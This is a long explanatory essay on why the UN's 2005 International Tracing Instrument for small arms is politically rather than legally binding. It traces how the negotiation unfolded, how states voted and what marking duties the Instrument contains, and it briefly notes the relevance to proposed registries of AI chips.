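# Why the International Tracing Instrument is politically binding, and what its negotiation suggests for AI chips

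## What is the International Tracing Instrument, and what does "politically binding" mean?

The International Tracing Instrument is diplomats' short name for the UN General Assembly's *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), which covers small arms and light weapons, from pistols to shoulder-fired missiles. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 December 2005, and it applies to every UN member state. Governments promise to ensure that weapons carry identifying marks, to keep records of the marked weapons, and to help one another find out where an illicit weapon came from. The promise is "politically binding", which means that governments made it publicly and expect one another to keep it, but it creates no obligation under international law.

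An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, usually in a data center. Some proposals for controlling these chips rely on a registry of individual chips, which would need serial numbers, ownership records and governments willing to answer each other's questions. Governments have already negotiated similar duties for rifles, so people who design chip agreements might study those negotiations.

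### How a trace works, and where it breaks

Suppose police seize a rifle from a smuggler. They establish that it is illicit under their own law and read the marks on its frame, which give the maker, the country of manufacture and a serial number. Their national contact office sends these to the country of manufacture, along with the model and calibre, why the rifle is illicit and how the police intend to use the answer. Officials there look up the serial number and find that the factory exported the rifle to a dealer in a third country. The police then ask that country, where the dealer's records show a sale to a licensed buyer and no later transfer. That buyer is the last lawful holder, so the rifle entered the illicit market somewhere between the buyer and the smuggler. Investigators can start from the buyer's name and the date of the sale.

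Real traces are messier. After gunmen killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, Interpol and the French police asked Serbia's interior ministry to check the serial numbers of seven firearms. According to DW's *Guns linked to Paris attacks made in Serbia* (2015), the head of the Zastava arms factory confirmed that his company had made all seven and told the authorities where they had gone. Most had gone to army bases in the Yugoslav republics before the country broke up. Company records showed two rifles going to Croatia and one each to Bosnia, Macedonia and Slovenia. Another serial number matched an M92 pistol that Zastava had legally exported to Century Arms, a Florida dealer, in May 2013.

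All of these were first recipients. A manufacturer knows whom it sold to but usually little about what happened next, so each answer from Serbia started another inquiry elsewhere. The pistol's publicly known trail stopped in Florida. The Associated Press' *Dealer* reported that it was unclear how the gun had got back to Europe. Century Arms said it was "unable to confirm" that a gun it had sold was the one in Paris, according to News4JAX's *Florida arms seller can't confirm gun's link to Paris attacks* (2015).

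A missing serial number can stop a trace, because there is nothing to look up. The Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots*, a detailed account of the tracing talks whose main author advised their chairman, points out that many weapons in government stockpiles carry no marks and cannot be traced once they leak out of them. These stockpiles are a key source of weapons for war zones. A missing import mark is a smaller problem, but it forces the police to start at the factory, perhaps decades and several owners back, instead of in the country that imported the weapon.

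Missing or unclear records can also prevent tracing. Lewis (2016), in *Tracking the illicit traffic in weapons*, describes a scenario he expects customs officers to recognize, in which a government receives an assault rifle in the mid-1970s and a customs post finds it forty years later, after the sale records have disappeared. Such a rifle may be impossible to trace even if its marks are legible. Sometimes the people who recover a weapon also describe it too poorly for others to trace it. The Small Arms Survey (2009) reviewed records from weapons collection programs run by the UN and associated bodies, and judged about 75 percent of the records too ambiguous for tracing.

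### The terms

In the Instrument, small arms are broadly weapons for one person, such as pistols and rifles. Light weapons are broadly those for a crew of two or three, and include portable anti-aircraft missile launchers. Both must be "man-portable", which excludes a few heavier weapons that need a vehicle, such as large recoilless rifles. The Instrument also excludes ammunition and antiques, and no weapon made after 1899 can count as an antique.

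During the negotiations, several states wanted to cover only weapons made to military specifications, a phrase from a 1997 UN expert panel. Others objected that this would exclude most civilian weapons and make the text useless against ordinary crime. According to the Small Arms Survey, the objectors prevailed, so the Instrument covers hunting rifles as well as military ones.

Marking means stamping, engraving or laser etching identifying information on the weapon itself. Record-keeping means keeping information about the marked weapon and its history, beginning with its manufacture. Tracing means following an illicit weapon through those records, from its maker or importer to the point where it became illicit. The government experts who did the preparatory work for the talks had expected a trace to normally end with the person or group that last possessed the weapon. The negotiators dropped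 that idea because they thought such an ending might be the exception in practice, and the example of the Paris pistol somewhat supports their view.

Under the Instrument, a weapon is illicit if it is illegal under the law of the country where it is found, if it was transferred in breach of a UN Security Council arms embargo, if it was made or transferred without a licence, or if it lacks the marks that the Instrument calls for.

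### How a treaty binds

A treaty binds a state in stages, and the state can stop at any of them. States first negotiate the treaty and sign it. Signing shows that a government intends to join, and the government must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty's own duties bind the state only after it ratifies, meaning that it formally declares its consent, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Even then, the duties begin only when the treaty enters into force, usually after a fixed number of states have ratified it.

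The UN General Assembly adopted the Firearms Protocol, a treaty on the illicit making and trafficking of firearms, on 31 May 2001. The treaty needed forty ratifications and did not enter into force until 3 July 2005, about two weeks after diplomats had finished negotiating the Tracing Instrument. By October 2022 it had 122 parties. The United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, had not ratified it by early 2022, and a treaty places no duties on states that have not joined it.

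Under the international rules on state responsibility, a government that breaks a treaty must stop the breach and repair the harm. The states it has wronged may, within limits, suspend some of their own obligations toward it, and they can take it to an international court if both sides have accepted that court's jurisdiction. A government is unlikely to sue over one unanswered tracing request, but under a treaty it could accuse the other state of breaking the law, which it could not do under a politically binding instrument.

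### How a political commitment differs

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has had non-binding agreements on its program since 2023. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reproduces the definition that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026. It covers a written agreement between states, or involving international organizations, "which, as such, does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law.

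The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) explained on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee that a non-binding text may still help lawyers interpret a treaty and can have binding effects under a country's internal law. For example, a state that writes the Instrument's record-keeping standards into its firearms statute binds its own gun dealers, even though the Instrument gives it no legal obligation to other states.

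Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the governments that made it intended. Fife reported that a clear statement in the text that it is non-binding is normally enough, though other clauses may contradict it. If there is no such statement, lawyers weigh the other evidence of intention together. The title alone is weak evidence. For example, the International Court of Justice has treated a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty.

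An instrument's vocabulary is one sign of whether it is legally binding. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), lists the terms used in each kind of text. Treaties use "shall", "obligations", "articles" and "enter into force", while non-binding texts use "will", "commitments", "paragraphs" and "come into effect". The Tracing Instrument mostly uses the non-binding terms. On record-keeping, for example, paragraph 11 reads "States will ensure that accurate and comprehensive records are established", where the Firearms Protocol uses "shall".

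However, the verb "will" does not settle whether the Instrument is legally binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns American negotiators that a commitment with "will" in it may still be legally binding, and generally recommends avoiding the word in non-binding documents. The Instrument also has a formal preamble, which the Australian guidance recommends leaving out of such documents. The stronger evidence is that the text has no procedure for signature or ratification, and that the states negotiating it agreed on their last evening that it would be political in character.

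The commitment still matters. The *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* acknowledges that such texts may carry "significant moral or political weight". A government that ignores its promises can expect criticism from other governments, and perhaps less help with its own tracing requests. Other states decide whether to respond in these ways.

### Why the General Assembly's vote did not make it law

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make binding decisions on internal matters such as the UN budget, but it can only make recommendations on arms control. The Security Council has wider powers and could, as the Small Arms Survey notes, order states to help a UN peacekeeping operation trace weapons.

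The Assembly also adopted the Firearms Protocol, in 2001, and that vote did not make law either. The Protocol became law for its parties through their separate ratifications. The Tracing Instrument had no ratification stage, so the procedure ended with the Assembly's decision.

That decision passed by 151 votes to none with 25 abstentions, according to the voting tables of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Some of the abstainers had explained their position when the Assembly's disarmament committee considered the text that October. According to the summary published by the United Nations (2005), Jamaica's delegate was "profoundly disappointed" that the text was not legally binding and predicted that it would do little to stem the illicit trade.

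But the Instrument applied immediately to all 191 countries then in the UN, including arms producers that had stayed out of the Firearms Protocol. A treaty would have applied only to the states that ratified it, and only after a delay.

### The path to the negotiations

The first binding rules came from the Americas, where the Organization of American States adopted the Inter-American firearms convention in November 1997. The convention sets standards for marking, record-keeping and tracing. It has been in force since July 1998 and binds only its parties in that region. Also in 1997, a UN expert panel recommended a study of marking. International Alert (2000), a peacebuilding charity, pointed to further regional agreements in Europe and southern Africa and urged governments to agree on global minimum standards.

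France and Switzerland brought the idea to the UN in a discussion paper in March 2000. They followed it with a paper on a tracing mechanism in January 2001 and a workshop in Geneva two months later. The Small Arms Survey also records contributions from outside government. GRIP, a research group in Brussels, published a study in favor of new measures, and an international federation of sport shooting groups held a workshop in Sardinia on marking standards and common serial number codes.

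Two UN texts followed in 2001, and neither closed the gap. The Firearms Protocol, adopted in May, was legally binding and required marking and record-keeping. But it excluded many transfers between governments and weapons without a barrel, such as portable missile launchers, and it had only one general provision on cooperation in tracing. In July, a UN conference agreed the Programme of Action, a political plan against the illicit small arms trade that covered all states but did not define the weapons it dealt with. Many governments at the conference wanted to recommend talks on a legally binding tracing instrument, but the final text recommended only that the UN study "the feasibility of developing" an instrument, without specifying what kind.

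An expert group with members from 23 states, led by the Indian ambassador Rakesh Sood, carried out the study. The United Nations' *Third Session of Group of Governmental Experts on Tracing Illicit Small Arms* (2003) states that the General Assembly had asked it to examine whether an instrument for identifying and tracing illicit weapons was feasible. The group met three times between July 2002 and June 2003. According to the summary of the UN Secretary-General's *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2003), the group's report reviewed the existing regional and international rules and the technical, legal and policy problems of tracing.

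The experts concluded unanimously that an instrument was desirable and feasible, and they recommended that the Assembly decide at its next session to negotiate one. But some members would not support recommending a legally binding instrument, so the group wrote that its character would emerge from the negotiations. The group was also vague about whether the negotiations should cover ammunition.

The UN General Assembly took up the recommendation in resolution 58/241 of 23 December 2003, *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2004). Its disarmament committee had usually approved the yearly resolution on small arms without a vote. This time, the United Nations reported, the committee voted 162 to 1, with the United States against. The full Assembly then adopted the text without a vote.

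The resolution set up a working group open to all member states and gave it three two-week sessions. The new instrument was to complement states' existing commitments and take account of their "national security and legal interests". The Assembly borrowed the experts' wording on legal form, which said that the character of the instrument "will be determined in the course of negotiations". The mandate covered "illicit small arms and light weapons", and the resolution does not contain the word "ammunition".

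## Why did the negotiators settle on a political instrument when most states wanted a treaty?

The working group decided the Instrument's legal form by consensus rather than by vote, and the United States refused a treaty from the first session to the last. Late on the final evening, the states that wanted a treaty accepted a political text because otherwise there would have been no agreement.

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from the Small Arms Survey, whose main author, Glenn McDonald, was advising the chairman. McDonald and Peter Batchelor also wrote a second account, in *Taking Action on Small Arms*, a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. McDonald was well placed to see what happened, but he also had some reason to judge the chairman's work kindly. The UN's records of the debates in late 2005 are a useful check, because governments explained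 there what they had wanted and why some were unhappy.

### Six weeks of talks

The working group met in New York in early February 2004 to organize itself. According to a United Nations report, it elected Anton Thalmann of Switzerland as its chairman by acclamation. It also took over the rules of procedure of the 2001 conference that had agreed the Programme of Action. Its three two-week sessions followed in June 2004, January–February 2005 and June 2005. Scoop's *Illicit Weapons Report Gives Guidelines On Tracing* puts the total at 58 meetings, which fits a pace of about two a day. (The article also calls the group a 15-member panel, but it was open to every UN member.)

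Thalmann began with a "non-paper", a discussion document without official status. He drew on the report of the 2002–2003 expert group to set out practices that states already shared, and he listed the issues they disagreed on. Delegates had no draft text at the first session, so they exchanged views. They discussed the legal form on the third day and were sharply divided. In the second half of the session they answered Thalmann's questionnaires on marking, record-keeping and tracing, and he used their answers to write a first draft.

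Non-governmental groups could watch only the first four days of the negotiations, because on 17 June 2004 the delegates closed all remaining meetings to them. The International Action Network on Small Arms, which campaigns for tighter controls, had asked that it and the main federation of sport shooting groups be allowed to stay as observers. Both groups presented their recommendations just before the closure. After that they lobbied delegates outside the room and handed out position papers, and a few experts from industry and the campaigns attended as members of national delegations. The Small Arms Survey judges that neither side had much influence on the result. The closure therefore probably did not prevent a treaty, though it did allow governments to oppose one without these groups watching.

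Thalmann consulted Interpol in September 2004 and governments in October, and the UN circulated his first draft in December. Delegates went through it at the second session, and he gave them a revised draft in the session's second week and a third in mid-April 2005. By then they had debated the legal form again and come no closer to agreement. So he left the question open in every draft and worded the provisions, as far as he could, to suit either a treaty or a political text.

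The last session opened on 6 June 2005. Delegates read through the third draft repeatedly and adopted each paragraph once nobody objected, subject to final approval by their governments. For the hardest issues, Thalmann appointed four delegations as facilitators to consult the others and look for a compromise. Belgium took import marking, Brazil the definition of small arms and light weapons, South Africa ammunition, and India the legal form.

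On Thursday 16 June, the facilitators reported that a definition was within reach but that states were still far apart on the other three issues. States had also begun to argue about whether UN peacekeeping operations should have a role in the Instrument. That evening Thalmann issued a package proposal with a compromise on every outstanding issue except the legal form, which he left out because the divisions over it were too deep.

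On the morning before the working group's mandate ran out, most states again called for a treaty, and one state said it could not accept a treaty. Others stressed the need for consensus, which in practice meant a political text. A few suggested, for the first time, leaving the question to the General Assembly. When the last meeting began that afternoon, much of the content was also unresolved. Delegates agreed on most of the package before a late-afternoon break and settled import marking, peacekeeping and ammunition that evening. Late that night they adopted the remaining paragraphs, agreed that the Instrument would be political, and approved their report to the Assembly, all by consensus.

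Thalmann briefed governments on the result the following month. According to the United Nations summary of that meeting, he acknowledged that the dispute over the Instrument's nature had been difficult to resolve, and he presented the consensus as evidence of political will. In the autumn, several states that had joined the consensus made clear that they were less pleased with it.

### Who wanted a treaty

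The European Union and ten associated states declared support for a treaty, as did the Latin American, Caribbean and sub-Saharan African states. Together these groups included roughly 115 of the UN's 191 members, although individual governments did not necessarily share their group's view. According to the United Nations, Norway's delegate said in July 2005 that the Secretary-General had also endorsed a recommendation by a high-level panel on security threats for legally binding agreements on marking and tracing.

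The United States announced its opposition to a treaty at the first session and repeated it throughout the negotiations. The Small Arms Survey reports that Egypt, Israel and Japan also expressed a preference for a political instrument at various times, but in "more hesitant, ambiguous terms".

The Control Arms campaign, run jointly by Amnesty International, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms, named a different set of opponents: the United States, Iran and Egypt. Both lists include the United States and Egypt, but only the campaign's includes Iran, and only the Survey's includes Israel and Japan. The Survey's list deserves more weight because McDonald had access to the negotiations, while the campaigners had been outside the room since the fourth day and relied on what delegates told them. But the lists may also reflect slightly different criteria, since a campaign looking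 for someone to blame might leave out a government that had only hinted at a preference.

Both lists are probably incomplete. The Survey says that the real extent of the opposition is impossible to assess because nobody called a vote. A government that did not want a treaty had little reason to say so while the United States was blocking one. Russia and China, both major arms producers, appear on neither list.

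Support for a treaty may also have been weaker than it looked. *French Response to Demarche on Marking and Tracing* (2005), a confidential U.S. Embassy Paris cable that was later leaked, describes a conversation on 20 January 2005, four days before the second session. The French foreign ministry's official for small arms told an American diplomat that France was not a strong proponent of a binding text. He said France would support European initiatives to keep the EU together, and would join a consensus if one emerged. He advised the Americans to state their opposition at the outset, warning that several countries would otherwise try to force the text through as a treaty when it was nearly complete.

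The official was also suspicious of the treaty's strongest supporters. He suggested that Germany, a major small arms supplier, was proposing strict measures to impress campaigners at home and could say "we tried" when the measures failed. He thought the campaigners wanted the talks to fail too, so that they could push for a separate convention like the one banning landmines.

This was one official's view, given to a government that had come to press its own position. The cable contains no evidence for the motives he attributed to Germany or the campaigners, and the Small Arms Survey says the campaigners had welcomed the talks in the hope of a binding instrument. He is more credible on France's own position, because he was responsible for the subject. His account suggests that at least one large EU member did not mind much which form the Instrument took.

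### The arguments for and against a treaty

The Small Arms Survey lists ten arguments from each side but adds that they seemed to have little or no influence on delegations that already had a position. The arguments are still worth testing because diplomats are likely to hear most of them again whenever they discuss a new agreement.

Opponents of a treaty said there was too little time to negotiate one. They had a point, because much was still unsettled on the last afternoon. But Thalmann had written his drafts to suit either form, so much of the text could have gone into a treaty. The negotiators would still have needed clauses on ratification, entry into force and amendment, and some governments would have wanted to check every sentence again before accepting it as law. However, the General Assembly had set the six-week limit itself and could have extended it. Lack of time is therefore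 a better explanation for the absence of a treaty in June 2005 than an argument against ever having one.

Opponents also pointed to how long a treaty takes to enter into force. The Firearms Protocol took just over four years after its adoption, while the General Assembly adopted the Tracing Instrument less than six months after negotiators agreed it. This advantage was real but smaller than these dates suggest, because governments still had to change their laws and appoint people to answer requests, and many had barely started in late 2005.

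The next argument was that some states would find a treaty hard to ratify. The United States, for example, had signed the Inter-American firearms convention in 1997, but its Senate had still not approved it when the tracing talks ended. The argument is a little circular, because a government's difficulty in ratifying a treaty partly reflects its own lack of enthusiasm. But whatever the cause, the other delegations probably could not have obtained more than a political commitment from the United States.

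The best argument made by opponents of a treaty was that a text agreed by consensus would apply to every UN member, including every producer of small arms. Universal coverage matters more for tracing than for many other subjects, because most traces start with the country of manufacture. If that country has made no commitment to answer, the police may learn nothing, however many other states have joined the treaty. Supporters of a treaty could reply that a firm promise from most states might be worth more than a weak one from all, but this is less convincing when the missing states are the ones that hold the records.

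Opponents of a treaty also argued that governments would be more cautious about what they promised in one. The finished text partly supports this. Under the Instrument, states are to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, while the Firearms Protocol requires only ten. But the Protocol makes import marking mandatory, while the Instrument provides for it only "to the extent possible". So a political form did not always produce bolder commitments, at least when every state had to agree to them.

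A related argument was that a political instrument could work as well as a treaty if its commitments were precise and governments had the will to carry them out. Commitments can be precise without being legally binding, and the Instrument's definition of small arms and light weapons reads much like one in a treaty. But the argument also depends on political will, and supporters of a treaty wanted one largely because they expected some governments to lack it.

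Four of the supporters' ten arguments amount to the same claim, that states take law more seriously than political promises, which makes law more effective and easier to enforce. This is plausible, but the supporters tended not to explain how enforcement would work. Lawsuits over tracing requests are unlikely, so the more realistic benefit is that an official who wants to comply can tell colleagues that the law requires it.

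The two sides also disagreed about whether governments needed a treaty to change their laws. Each was probably right about some countries. A government with a cooperative parliament can amend its firearms act whenever it likes, but elsewhere an official may have to point to an international obligation to get the subject onto the agenda. An existing treaty, the Firearms Protocol, seems to have helped some governments implement the Instrument. When the Small Arms Survey asked governments about their plans in late 2005, several were already revising their laws to implement the Protocol and seemed to be using the occasion to make changes for the Instrument as well.

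Both sides appealed to precedent. Opponents of a treaty said that the tracing talks belonged to the Programme of Action, which was political, so the result should be political too. Supporters feared that a second political text would set the pattern for everything that followed. Speaking for a large group of Latin American states in October 2005, Uruguay's delegate said that they had read the Programme as a road map toward further instruments and the tracing talks as a precedent for later work on arms transfers (United Nations, *First Committee, 20th meeting*, 2005). The Programme's text recommended only a study, so it does not settle which side read it correctly.

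Finally, opponents warned that a treaty would be difficult to revise. This is generally true, because an amendment to a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, whereas a political text can be changed as soon as all states agree. But where states work by consensus, the governments that weakened the text must also agree to any change, so a political text may still be hard to strengthen.

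### Why the majority gave way

Under consensus, a text passes if no state formally objects, so each government has a veto. The treaty's supporters outnumbered its opponents many times over, but they could not outvote them in the working group. The Small Arms Survey gives two reasons why the supporters accepted a political text. They wanted to keep the gains they had made on marking, records and cooperation, and they wanted to preserve consensus itself, which until then had been the usual approach in UN small arms negotiations.

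The order of the work helped the opponents of a treaty. By the last evening, delegates had provisionally adopted most of the Instrument, paragraph by paragraph, but had yet to settle its legal form. A supporter who held out for a treaty at that point would have risked losing a nearly finished text. This put more pressure on treaty supporters than on the United States, probably because they cared more about having an agreement. The United States had cast the only vote against the 2003 resolution that set up the talks, so other delegations had reason to think it could accept their failure. The French official had instead expected treaty supporters to use the last stage to push their preference through.

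Supporters of a treaty could, in principle, have bypassed the veto. The General Assembly can decide by vote, so its members could have asked for a treaty text or new talks. Willing states could also have negotiated outside the UN, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. But either route would have produced a treaty without the United States and probably without several other arms producers.

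On 8 December 2005, the General Assembly voted on both the Tracing Instrument and a resolution supporting the landmine treaty. Seventeen states abstained on the landmine resolution, including the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and Iran. According to the United Nations record, all 17 voted for the Tracing Instrument. The political text had therefore won support from states that did not endorse a humanitarian arms treaty. A tracing treaty might have lost some of them, but the comparison is only suggestive, since governments had military reasons to keep landmines that do not apply to serial numbers on rifles.

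A treaty among the supporters alone would also have added less than it might seem, because many of them had already joined a regional convention or the Firearms Protocol, which was about to enter into force. It would have filled gaps in the Protocol, but they already had binding rules on marking and record-keeping. They could get a commitment from the states that had stayed outside those agreements only through these talks.

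Paragraph 38 of the Instrument made the concession easier. In it, states agree to review the Instrument's implementation and "future development" at the conferences that review the Programme of Action. The Small Arms Survey calls this part of the bargain that allowed disappointed states to accept the result, and notes that future development could include making some or all of the commitments legally binding. The paragraph did not promise a treaty, but it let supporters propose one again at these conferences, where the same governments could still refuse.

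### The votes of October and December 2005

The text then went to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Switzerland introduced a one-sentence decision to adopt the Instrument. According to the United Nations (2005) summary, the decision's sponsors included the United States, Israel and Japan, which had preferred a political text, as well as Russia, India and most of the EU.

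The committee approved the decision on 26 October by 145 votes to none, with 24 Latin American and Caribbean states and Cambodia abstaining. The Latin American and Caribbean states that spoke that day complained that the agreement did not go far enough.

Uruguay explained the abstention on behalf of 16 governments: the members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and its associated states, joined by Mexico and five Central American countries. According to the United Nations record, its delegate said they had wanted a legally binding instrument that also covered ammunition. They had supported the consensus in June and would carry out the Instrument, which was compatible with their duties under the Inter-American convention. They abstained because they remained committed to a treaty, and they intended to use paragraph 38 to pursue one. Uruguay said almost all delegations had wanted a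 treaty throughout the talks.

Mexico endorsed that statement. Its delegate praised Thalmann's efforts but said that the minority had often imposed its will on the majority during the negotiation. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, speaking for the Caribbean Community, blamed "the obstructive tactics of a very few delegations" and said that their reasons were still unclear. Neither speaker named the delegations.

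Jamaica was already a party to the Firearms Protocol and the Inter-American convention, and it objected that the Assembly was now asking it to implement weaker provisions, which would dilute rules it had written into its own law. It also thought that the countries that make small arms should bear the main burden, and that the Instrument's obligations on them were too weak. The first complaint seems legally overstated, because a political text does not release anyone from a treaty, but it is more reasonable politically, since a government reluctant to meet the stricter standard could now point to a softer one that the whole UN had approved. The second complaint applies to many importing countries, which suffer from the illicit trade but have to rely on records kept in other countries.

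Belize, Cuba, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti and Suriname voted in favor rather than abstain with others in the region, though Guyana said that a binding instrument would have shown a stronger commitment. The EU regretted that the Instrument was not legally binding but supported it and asked others not to break the consensus. France's delegate acknowledged the fear that a non-binding text might set a bad precedent, but argued that abandoning consensus on small arms would set a much more dangerous one.

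A second vote that afternoon showed that the search for consensus could also restrict the treaty's supporters outside the working group. A separate resolution on small arms included a paragraph calling on all states to implement the Instrument. Mexico had asked the resolution's sponsors to mention the existing binding agreements as well. According to Mexico, they refused because it could not guarantee that every UN member would accept the change. The committee kept the paragraph by 162 votes to none, with only Mexico and Jamaica abstaining. Disarmament Diplomacy's *2005 First Committee Resolutions* (2005) interprets the abstentions as objections to the Instrument's legal form and the rejection of the amendment, not to marking and tracing themselves. Both governments' statements support this interpretation.

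When the full Assembly adopted the Instrument on 8 December, 25 states again abstained. The United Nations record shows that Cambodia, which had abstained in October, now voted in favor, and that Trinidad and Tobago, which had not taken part in the October vote, abstained. This left only Latin American and Caribbean states among the abstainers. Explaining its position on the related small arms resolution, Mexico told the Assembly that states were adopting instruments "on the basis of the lowest common denominator".

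These abstentions carried little risk. In June a single formal objection could have blocked the Instrument, and none of these states made one. By the autumn a majority in favor was certain, so a government could register its dissatisfaction without losing the Instrument. The votes are therefore a good guide to how many states were unhappy enough to say so, but they are poor evidence of how many would have preferred no agreement. African states had also wanted a treaty, but all those that took part in the December vote voted yes.

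### How well theories of hard and soft law explain the outcome

Scholars of international relations often call binding agreements "hard law" and non-binding or vague ones "soft law". Three well-known works try to explain why governments choose one or the other, and the tracing talks are a reasonable test of those explanations.

Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), gave four reasons for avoiding a treaty. Governments may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the freedom to renegotiate, or to reach an agreement quickly. Delegations that opposed a tracing treaty gave the last three reasons almost unchanged. The first fits less well, because the Instrument is a public document that the General Assembly adopted in a recorded vote, and its sponsors wanted governments to know about it. If the United States was avoiding such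 a pledge, it was because the pledge would be legally formal, not because it would be visible.

Lipson's reasons explain why some governments preferred a political text, but not why that preference won when most of the states that declared a view wanted a treaty. The outcome also depended on how the working group made decisions. A majority vote would probably have produced a treaty text, which the United States would then have declined to join.

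In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal deal more directly with disagreement. They describe hard law as a combination of legal obligation, precise rules, and delegation of authority to a court or other body to interpret and apply those rules. Law becomes softer as any of these weakens. They argue that softer arrangements are easier to negotiate, require states to give up less sovereignty, and help states with different interests and different amounts of power to compromise.

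On Abbott and Snidal's three measures, the Instrument has no legal obligation and very little delegation, but many of its provisions are fairly precise. Delegates showed almost no interest in creating a new institution, even a small one to pass on information. Sovereignty was clearly also a concern. The section on records is short partly because record-keeping touches on national control of civilian gun ownership, and some states had constitutional limits to consider. The division over a treaty also roughly matches what Abbott and Snidal say about power. Small importing states such as Jamaica wanted law to constrain the producers, and the most powerful state in the negotiations did not want that constraint. But the EU included several large arms producers and officially wanted a treaty, so power and commercial interest explain only part of the division.

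Abbott and Snidal also treat soft law as a possible step toward hard law, because states can learn from a modest agreement and strengthen it later. Paragraph 38 of the instrument follows the same logic, but in 2005 the negotiators could only hope that states would use later review conferences to strengthen it.

Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) argues that governments make trade-offs among an agreement's legal form, its depth, and its structure for reviewing their performance. Depth is how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. States that insist on a binding text may therefore have to accept shallower commitments or weaker review than they could ask for in a pledge.

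The tracing case gives mixed support to the idea that states accept stronger commitments when an instrument is not legally binding. The political form might have made possible longer record-keeping, a broader range of weapons and detailed tracing procedures. The wording on reporting is also fairly firm (states "will report" on implementation every two years). But the import marking provision is weaker than the one in the Firearms Protocol, and a state may refuse a tracing request for reasons of national security. If the treaty's supporters gave up legal form in exchange for stronger commitments, they gained little on those two points.

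The timing also makes the trade hard to demonstrate. Delegates had provisionally adopted many of the paragraphs before they agreed on the legal form, and Thalmann had worded the draft to work as either a treaty or a political instrument. Delegates may have accepted longer record-keeping because they already expected a political text, since the United States had ruled out a treaty a year earlier. They may equally have accepted it because rifles last for decades and ten years of records would be too short under any agreement, the reason many delegations gave at the time.

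## Which duties for each individual weapon did states accept, and which did they weaken?

Delegates knew of a stronger version of most duties in the Instrument, either from the Firearms Protocol or from a proposal by a government or research group. The wording of the final text is a good guide to how much of each stronger version states accepted. States "will ensure" some things, but they only "encourage" others or promise them "to the extent possible".

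The most ambitious proposals came from GRIP, the Brussels research group. It gave the expert group and state delegations a model convention, and argued that marks and registers can control weapons only if combined with physical inspections. In *Marking and Tracing of Small Arms and Light Weapons*, Berkol recommended recording every weapons transaction in a common register, open to states and eventually to authorized investigators. Berkol also proposed an international agency to collect information on transfers, follow weapons after their sale and investigate when they were diverted. A technical study by the Small Arms Survey (2003) and UNIDIR had set out low-, middle- and high-cost options for a tracing system, which gave governments some warning that the choice was partly about money.

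Thalmann aimed lower, telling the last session that his third draft preserved the standards already in the Firearms Protocol, the Programme of Action and the expert group's report.

### Marks on new weapons

Marking at manufacture seems to have caused little dispute. Batchelor and McDonald, in the UNIDIR collection, do not list it among the disagreements from the first session. Under paragraph 8(a), states will require every weapon made under their jurisdiction or control to carry a unique mark giving the manufacturer's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number.

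The Instrument's wording on marking comes largely from the United Nations' *Protocol Against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), with a few additions. The Protocol allows the mark to show the "country or place" of manufacture, whereas the Instrument requires the country. This is a sensible change, because foreign police need to know which government to ask and may not recognize the name of a factory town. The Instrument also encourages states to have the year, model and calibre marked, which would help because traces often fail when the weapon is badly described.

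Both texts make an exception for states that mark weapons with geometric symbols. A triangle or star that identifies a factory may mean nothing to people who don't know the system, so states may keep such symbols only with a numeric or alphanumeric code. The whole mark must be unique and let every other state readily identify the country of manufacture. It doesn't have to name the manufacturer, so the police depend on that country's officials to decode the rest. They would have had to write to those officials anyway, so the exception does little harm.

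The Instrument uses the phrase "national prerogative" three times, for the choice of marking methods, record-keeping methods and tracing systems. Each time, it lets governments choose the means but requires a particular result. A government may choose how to mark its weapons, for example, but the marks must be on an exposed surface, visible without tools, readable, durable and, as far as technically possible, recoverable if someone tries to remove them. The main mark "should" also go on a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon, such as the frame.

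The Firearms Protocol has no equivalent standards, though some regional treaties are more exact than either global text. *Comparative Analysis of Post-Manufacture Marking Instruments and Practices for Small Arms* (Persi Paoli, 2009) compares the two global texts with four regional ones. The Nairobi Protocol, which covers the Great Lakes region and the Horn of Africa, requires marks on the barrel, frame and slide. The operating procedures for southern Africa's firearms protocol call for stamping at least 0.2 millimetres deep. A global rule that specific would have forced some manufacturers to change their methods.

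### The dispute over import marks

The Firearms Protocol requires its parties to ensure that every imported firearm is marked with the country of import. The expert group's report had called only for marks at manufacture "and, if necessary, import", which left each state to decide whether import marks were needed.

Thalmann's drafts followed the Protocol, and their mandatory wording remained until the last evening, when the compromise that Belgium had helped develop replaced it. Under paragraph 8(b), states will require "to the extent possible" a simple mark that identifies the country and, where possible, the year of import. They will also require a unique mark if the weapon has none. Like the Protocol, the paragraph exempts temporary imports, but it also exempts museum pieces.

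The paragraph begins by acknowledging that import marking is a requirement for parties to the Protocol. This makes it harder for a party to argue that the newer, softer text has replaced its treaty duty, which partly addresses Jamaica's complaint.

The main objection to marking weapons on import was cost. A factory can mark thousands of identical rifles as it makes them, but an importing country may have to unpack finished weapons of many types and mark each one. According to the Small Arms Survey, even the final wording was more than many countries had at first been willing to accept. Developing countries wanted a firm promise of aid, which could have paid for marking equipment. Instead, states "in a position to do so" agreed to "seriously consider" giving it.

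Import marking also raised concerns besides cost. In 2009 Australia still had no import marking rule and was consulting its state governments, industry and the public about one. According to Persi Paoli, Australia was concerned that the requirement raised serious technical and liability problems, particularly for civilian firearms. Presumably, whoever engraves a privately owned gun could be liable for damaging it.

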